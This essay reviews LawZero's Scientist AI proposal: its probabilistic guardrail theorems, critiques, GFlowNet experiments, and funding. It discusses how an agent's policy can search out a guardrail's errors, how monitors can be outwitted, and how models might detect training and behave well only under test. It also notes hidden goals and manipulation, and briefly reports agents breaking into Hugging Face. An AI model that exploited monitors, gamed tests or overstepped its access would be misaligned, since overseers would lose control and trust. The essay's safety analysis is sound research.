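The guardrail, a separate defense, compares two of the Predictor's estimates for each answer: the probability of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer, and the probability if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if release would raise the estimated log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by a set threshold or more. An increase in probability from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.7, as does an increase from 50% to 67%. The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which would be wrong for a system that warns doctors of heart attacks.

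The guardrail's caution depends on how it combines conflicting theories. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the chance of harm from an action is 1%, 1% and 50% under them, respectively. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

| Estimate used | Chance of harm | Verdict at a 5% threshold | Verdict at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
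| Likeliest theory | 1% | Allow | Allow |
| Average over the posterior | 5.9% | Block | Allow |
| Most cautious plausible theory | 50% | Block | Block |

*Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which Bengio published in February 2024, argued for the last of these, that a guardrail should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones and predicts such harm, the guardrail will block the action. Including a false theory can only make the guardrail too cautious. Bengio considered missing a true theory the serious danger, because the guardrail can then be confidently wrong.

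*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a theorem. The paper ranks the theories by posterior probability and counts a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. In the example, the theory that predicts 50% harm qualifies only if α is 0.1 or less. The theorem states that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm from any action never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories. This holds even if the distribution of the data changes over time.

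The proof uses the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, Bayesian updating does not raise the inverse of its posterior probability on average. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. If it never falls that low, its posterior stays above α. Since the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, and the highest estimate in the plausible set is at least as high as its own. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, a simpler rule works after enough observations, though the theorem doesn't give the number needed. This rule uses the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, which in the example is again the one predicting 50%.

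Both results need a countable set of theories that includes the true one with a positive prior. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted online, objects that the bound guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing, and that checking whether it is there amounts to solving the original safety problem. Admitting programs of any length, as the 2026 paper does, would avoid the objection in principle, but it can require a tiny α. With a simplicity prior that halves with each added bit, a true theory of 100 bits needs an α of about 4 × 10⁻³² for a 95% guarantee. Almost any far-fetched theory would then count as plausible, and one that predicted disaster could block a harmless action.

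The researchers' own experiment shows a similar tension. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions whose average rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which allow 1,024 theories. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee only if α is below 0.00005, where the guardrail rejects almost everything. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging.

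Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action, since 25 such risks add up to a 93% chance of an explosion. Bengio noted in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the posterior could be calculated exactly in these toy settings, which made the conditions easy. A neural network would only approximate the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit the errors. The 2026 guardrail uses the Predictor's averaged estimate, so the 2024 bound doesn't cover it.

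### The 2026 theorem

The 2026 safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is *dangerous* if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this test. The theorem sorts Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss and uses two quantities:

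- *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random.
- *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

The theorem states that at every step t of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof takes three lines:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(band) × P_t(dangerous | band)

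≤ Σ P_t(band) × C_bad × P_0(dangerous | band)

≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(band) = C_bad × R_shell

The first line splits the probability by band, the second uses the definition of C_bad, and the third uses the definition of R_shell and the fact that the band probabilities add up to 1.

Bengio and colleagues remark that the theorem is algebraic once one grants that training enriches the dangerous share only to a limited degree. The strength of the bound depends on the size of the two factors. If R_shell is 10⁻¹² and C_bad is a million, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C_bad is 10¹², the bound is 1, which every probability satisfies. Nobody has measured either factor for a real network. Researchers could search a loss band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI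 that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) relies on informal arguments about these factors when it calls the chance "extremely small" under stated conditions.

The researchers argue that R_shell is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail would have to misjudge about 100 critical messages for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The researchers call the 1% illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

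The figure depends on the errors being independent. Suppose, in a variation not in the paper, that one Predictor in a thousand fails to recognize emotional dependence as a harm. That single blind spot could produce all 10,000 errors, so the dangerous share would be about 10⁻³, and with a C_bad of 1,000 the bound would rule nothing out. The design has some protection against this, because training must give a minimum weight to questions about harm, and a broad blind spot would raise the loss. But lowering the loss of a typical Predictor does not guarantee a small R_shell, since R_shell is the *largest* share in any band. According to the paper's appendix, the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalizes.

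The argument for C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous Predictors, so it could favor them only through an accidental correlation. The comparison is sensibly limited to Predictors with equal loss, since training makes accurate networks far more common. But even at equal loss, a trained network's errors often share a cause, whereas a random network's errors are mostly unrelated. Errors are dangerous when they are coordinated, so training could considerably raise the share of dangerous Predictors without any information about consequences.

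The same paper has a simpler result that doesn't depend on the limit on C_bad. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, deploying it with a guardrail becomes as safe as deploying the posterior with one. This result doesn't cover dangerous Predictors that training might produce before then. It also assumes that the posterior with its guardrail is safe over the whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small permitted risks can add up, as they did in the 2024 experiment.

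### Goals that nobody trained for

Training that ignores consequences might still produce a goal-seeker if goal-seekers are good at prediction. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, because goal-seeking systems can handle a wider range of problems than collections of special-purpose rules. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal-seeking process inside the Predictor would have to show up in the Explainer's stated reasons or produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so the process would have to reconstruct any plan each time. These are real obstacles, but the reply depends on C_bad being small, which is what the objection disputes. Training would favor the process for its accuracy, and the process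 could confine its harmful errors to questions too rare to affect the loss much.

A strong predictor will also model itself. Raymond D doubted the claim in the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues that Scientist AI would have no situational awareness, since a powerful system that generates hypotheses about the world will probably generate some about itself. The 2026 design requires this, because the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, a commenter defended such systems differently, arguing that an agent adjusts its outputs to how people will respond, whereas an oracle's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, regardless of the response. Self-knowledge alone therefore gives the Predictor no reason to manipulate anyone. But it would make any goal that did arise more dangerous, because a system that can forecast people's reactions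 already has much of the ability needed to manipulate them.

Raymond D also suggested that mismatches between the system's world model and reality could act like persistent goals, even if the system had no hidden ones. For example, if millions of people consulted a Predictor that slightly underestimated the risks of relying on AI, they would come to rely on AI more, as if the Predictor had been designed to encourage it. Bengio and colleagues answer that unintended errors will push in many different directions, so they will almost never reliably produce an outcome that is hard to achieve. This is convincing for outcomes that take many precise steps, such as escaping human oversight, but less so for those that a single steady bias can bring about.

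The commenters came closest to agreement when they treated safety as a matter of degree. One described a spectrum of training methods, from rewarding a system for a company's stock price over several years to scoring each output without regard to its effects. This commenter argued that dangerous agents are much less likely to emerge at the second end. Raymond D accepted that the proposal probably moves AI toward the second end, but doubted that its safeguards would hold against superhuman abilities.

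### Outside the theorem

The theorem addresses only goals that arise within a single Predictor. Bengio and colleagues list several other sources of harm that it doesn't cover:

- **Misuse.** People may put an honest Predictor's answers to harmful use.
- **Honest mistakes.** With too little data or computing power, the Predictor may overlook a hazard without any coordinated pattern of errors.
- **Agents built on top.** A scaffold that uses the Predictor to plan and act needs a safety argument of its own.
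- **Several Predictors.** The guarantee may not survive when multiple Predictors interact, even if each is safe alone.

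## Whether it can be built, and whether it would arrive in time

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have trained a Scientist AI. The case that somebody can build one rests on small experiments with GFlowNets, the proposal's similarity to ordinary language-model training, and Bengio's plans.

### What the GFlowNet experiments reached

An early test used causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to draw these graphs one arrow at a time, using prior times likelihood as the score. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior, and the network came very close to it. The researchers also applied the method to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. Eleven variables allow about 3 × 10²² graphs, too many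 to list, so they compared the samples with a graph biologists had already agreed on.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2024) moved from graphs to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. They fine-tuned a language model to write chains of reasoning that lead from a question to its answer. They scored each chain by the probability that the original model gave to the question, chain and answer together. One task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective from only ten labeled examples. Adding the GFlowNet step to ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on this task by about 11 percentage points. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a trajectory-balance loss to train models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Their largest model beat one trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, by about ten points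 on mathematics tests.

These results show that the losses work on real language models. They are much weaker evidence about learning a posterior over the world, because in each case the researchers had a score that was easy to compute. For the causal graphs, the score was a formula. Hu and colleagues took theirs from a language model, so their sampler learned which reasoning people would plausibly write, which is what Scientist AI is supposed to avoid. The *FlowRL* score mainly rewards correct final answers. Nobody has a comparable score for how well a theory of, say, a country's politics explains everything people have written about it.

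Even with a good score, a GFlowNet can learn the wrong distribution. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates this with a target made of several separate high-scoring regions. A network that explores in a common way, mostly following its own policy and occasionally acting at random, may keep sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresent the others. This is a milder version of the failure in the lawn example, where the network always began with rain. According to a bound in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), the number of samples needed for an accurate training estimate grows with the distance between the distribution the network samples from and the one it is trying to learn. Halving the permitted error quadruples that number. Training therefore needs the most samples when the network starts far from the answer, as it would with scientific theories.

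The theory of GFlowNet training has improved. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the average training loss to the error in the sampled distribution and gives convergence guarantees, including an analysis of how training progresses in finite time. But these results would apply to the Predictor only if LawZero trained it as a GFlowNet.

### What is missing from the design

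Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization, the sorting of training data into facts and claims, but give no finished algorithm for it. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin suggested having existing language models label who said what and pick out a conservative set of verified facts, and Bengio answered that this was the plan. He was also "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. But in the formal design, the Predictor can never revise a record it treats as observed, so an error rate of 0.1% in a billion factual records would leave a million permanent mistakes. These may be harmless if they are scattered at random, but a language model doing the sorting is likely to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

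The safety argument also requires training to start from random weights, because it relies on dangerous Predictors being rare among random networks. An existing language model has already learned to imitate people, including those who make harmful plans. Starting from such a model would save most of the cost of training, but the safety guarantee would no longer apply.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to try both routes. In one experiment, it would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary open models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the new objective and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues. The researchers also need to show that ability doesn't fall, but most of the open models they tried lost benchmark performance after a little fine-tuning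 on anything. Bengio suspects that the developers had overfitted those models to the benchmarks, in which case a lower score would be weak evidence that the new objective reduces ability.

A falling deception score would be encouraging but hard to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well for its duration. Research listed by LawZero gives a reason to take this seriously. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters as they processed a particular sentence, by blanking out part of that activity or adding noise to it. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, the models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes blank out activity during training, so a model might be able to use the disturbance as a sign that it is being trained. The experiment used existing language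 models, so it doesn't show whether a Predictor would have the same ability or any reason to use it.

### Learning causes without acting

Even if LawZero solves all of this, a system that only reads may still be unable to learn what causes what. For example, hospital records might show that patients who take a drug recover more often. The drug may help, or doctors may give it mainly to patients who were stronger to begin with. Both explanations can fit the records equally well, in which case more records of the same kind won't show which is right, and the system's answer will depend on its prior. A doctor could find out by assigning the drug at random. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can intervene in this way, but a passive predictor can't.

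But the Predictor can learn from interventions that others made. Its data would include randomized trials and the outputs of programs, and Bengio said in the interview that it could also train on records of what other agents did and what happened next. People's causal claims are evidence too, and so is the order of events, since effects don't precede their causes. All of this helps where somebody has already run the right experiment, which often hasn't happened in new areas of science.

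For those cases, Bengio proposes choosing experiments by their *information gain*, the amount by which a result is expected to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. In the wet lawn example, the posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has about 1.30 bits of uncertainty. Checking a rain gauge would remove 0.88 bits on average by settling whether it rained. Checking the sprinkler's log would remove 0.97 bits, so it is the better experiment. A scaffold could do this calculation with the Predictor's probabilities, while the guardrail rejects experiments that might hurt someone.

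Bengio acknowledges that a system that chooses experiments is an agent, and that with current methods it would need retraining or fine-tuning to learn from the results. So the objection holds against a purely passive scientist, and he answers it by letting the system choose experiments. This doesn't have to break consequence invariance, which allows the results to be used as ordinary records in a later training run. However, the 2026 theorem covers a single Predictor trained on a fixed dataset, so a laboratory that keeps choosing its own data would need a further argument.

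### Competing with agents

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why passive systems might lose out to agents. The first is that businesses will prefer a system that acts for itself, because it is faster and cheaper than one that advises a human. The second is that agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent can learn which data to collect and where to spend its computation. If the second reason is right, a developer that forgoes agency will have a system that is less capable as well as slower and more expensive.

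Bengio responded to similar worries in the 80,000 Hours interview by saying that Scientist AI could use the same network architectures and most of the same data as current models, so it would benefit from the rest of the field's progress. He expects it to be more capable for a given size, because it is trained to break its reasoning into statements that it can check against one another. He also argues that causal mechanisms stay the same when circumstances change, so a model that has learned them should cope better with unfamiliar situations. That would matter a great deal for a guardrail, which has to judge actions nobody has tried. This is still a prediction, and the small-model comparison would be its first real test.

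Practical skill is a harder case. Wiblin pointed out that knowledgeable models struggled to navigate a web page until developers trained them extensively to act. Bengio's answer was again to train on recorded attempts, which can come from any agent. This should work for skills that other companies' agents have already practiced. For a new skill, someone else's agent would have to make the first attempts, so Scientist AI would lag behind the systems it is meant to replace.

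Wiblin asked why the companies weren't investing in the approach if it really offered more capability. Bengio thought that they didn't yet understand it, since he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small changes to a method that already works. The mathematics, published in July, includes no measurement of capability, which a company would probably want to see before diverting staff to the approach.

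### From predictor to agent

Turning the Predictor into an agent takes very little code. A program can list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. Even without such a program, asking how to cure cancer might produce a plan whose first step is to build a powerful AI agent. The Predictor only assigns probabilities to statements, so the plan would have to come from a person, the Explainer or the scaffold, and the guardrail would then estimate the harm from releasing it. Whether the guardrail stops a dangerous plan depends on how well the Predictor can predict the behavior of an agent that doesn't exist yet.

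Bengio now treats this short step as an advantage. He told 80,000 Hours that his talks had put too much weight on the system's lack of agency, when the market clearly wants agents. He described a research program that starts with the guardrail and then builds an agent on the same principles. One network would estimate both the probability that an action achieves the user's goal safely and the probability that it causes harm. The first set of estimates would define the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions.

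The policy may find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand, with independent errors. A policy that searches through a thousand harmful proposals then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Even without any intent to harm, a search for whatever works best will tend to end up at the guardrail's errors if harmful shortcuts achieve the goal more reliably than safe methods.

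Bengio's first remedy is a confidence interval around each probability. If the guardrail estimates a 1% risk but the interval runs from 0% to 40%, the scaffold can refuse the action. In the example, if such intervals caught nine errors out of ten, the policy's chance of success over a thousand proposals would fall from 63% to about 10%. A search ten times as long would bring it back to 63%. The intervals therefore help most when the policy doesn't search for long.

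His second remedy addresses the search itself by using the same network for the policy and the guardrail. Developers then control the training of both and can avoid optimizing the policy in places where the guardrail is uncertain. Sharing a network also prevents the policy from becoming much smarter than the guardrail. However, it means that both have the same errors. If the network confidently but wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the policy won't avoid the action as harmful and the guardrail won't block it.

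Bengio said the guarantee doesn't depend on the confidence estimates. He expects the agent to have the same kind of protection as the Predictor, namely a vanishingly small probability of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly initialized network couldn't achieve. But the 2026 theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

The guardrail that LawZero plans to build first is in a more difficult position than the later agent, because it would check the actions of other companies' agents, whose training LawZero doesn't control. Bengio called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless", because an imperfect guardrail always has some way around it. An agent would be most likely to find that way if developers trained it against the guardrail or let it learn from past rejections. A company using the guardrail could avoid both, but only by keeping the guardrail's decisions out of the agent's training data.

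Even so, the guardrail might improve on current monitors. Bengio divides those into small classifiers, which a smarter agent can outwit, and full-scale language models, which may have hidden goals. Wiblin's example of the second kind was Anthropic's use of its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A guardrail trained differently from the agent would be less likely to share the agent's failings. Bengio thinks it could also be smaller than the agent, since it specializes in predicting harm. But his criticism of small classifiers also applies to a small guardrail, and one as capable as the agent would roughly double the computation required.

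### Money and time

In its June 2025 launch statement, LawZero (2025) named several donors, including the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, but gave no total. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* later put the initial sum at US$30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gave "$40 million" without specifying the currency. US$30 million was worth about CAN$41 million at the time, so both figures probably refer to the same amount. The Gates Foundation added a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms in August 2025. In the May 2026 interview, Bengio put the philanthropic total at about US$35 million.

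Larger government funding followed on September 16, 2026, when Canada and Germany jointly announced CAN$300 million (US$216 million) for LawZero, according to AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero's announcement (2026) says "up to" CAN$300 million, so the final amount could be lower. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). In November, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) again mentioned both countries' plans to invest, without giving a figure.

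Bengio told 80,000 Hours that hundreds of millions of dollars would be enough for a proof of concept. A full-scale model trained from scratch, the only kind the theorem could cover, would cost billions. He hopes that a successful demonstration will persuade companies, governments or philanthropists to pay for the full-scale model. Wiblin estimates that the leading companies are together spending hundreds of billions.

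Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero had roughly 40 staff in July and planned to have 100 within a year. Its managers had not settled on an eventual product. They wanted to start with a guardrail that attaches to existing models, and were also considering partnerships with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, and perhaps a complete model of their own. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

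Those products are supposed to check AI systems that are changing quickly. In July 2026, according to AFP, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the time a guardrail designed around this year's agents is ready, it will have to check more capable ones, and its developers will have little time to learn from its failures before the next generation arrives.

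Bengio has planned for this by asking for an "anytime answer", a program that will have produced something useful whenever time runs out. The early versions would be rough and would not satisfy the theorems' conditions, but he thinks they would still reduce the risk and leave more time for the remaining work. On that schedule, a fine-tuned guardrail could be in use within a year or two. The version with the mathematical guarantee has no announced date, and nobody has yet committed the billions it would cost.
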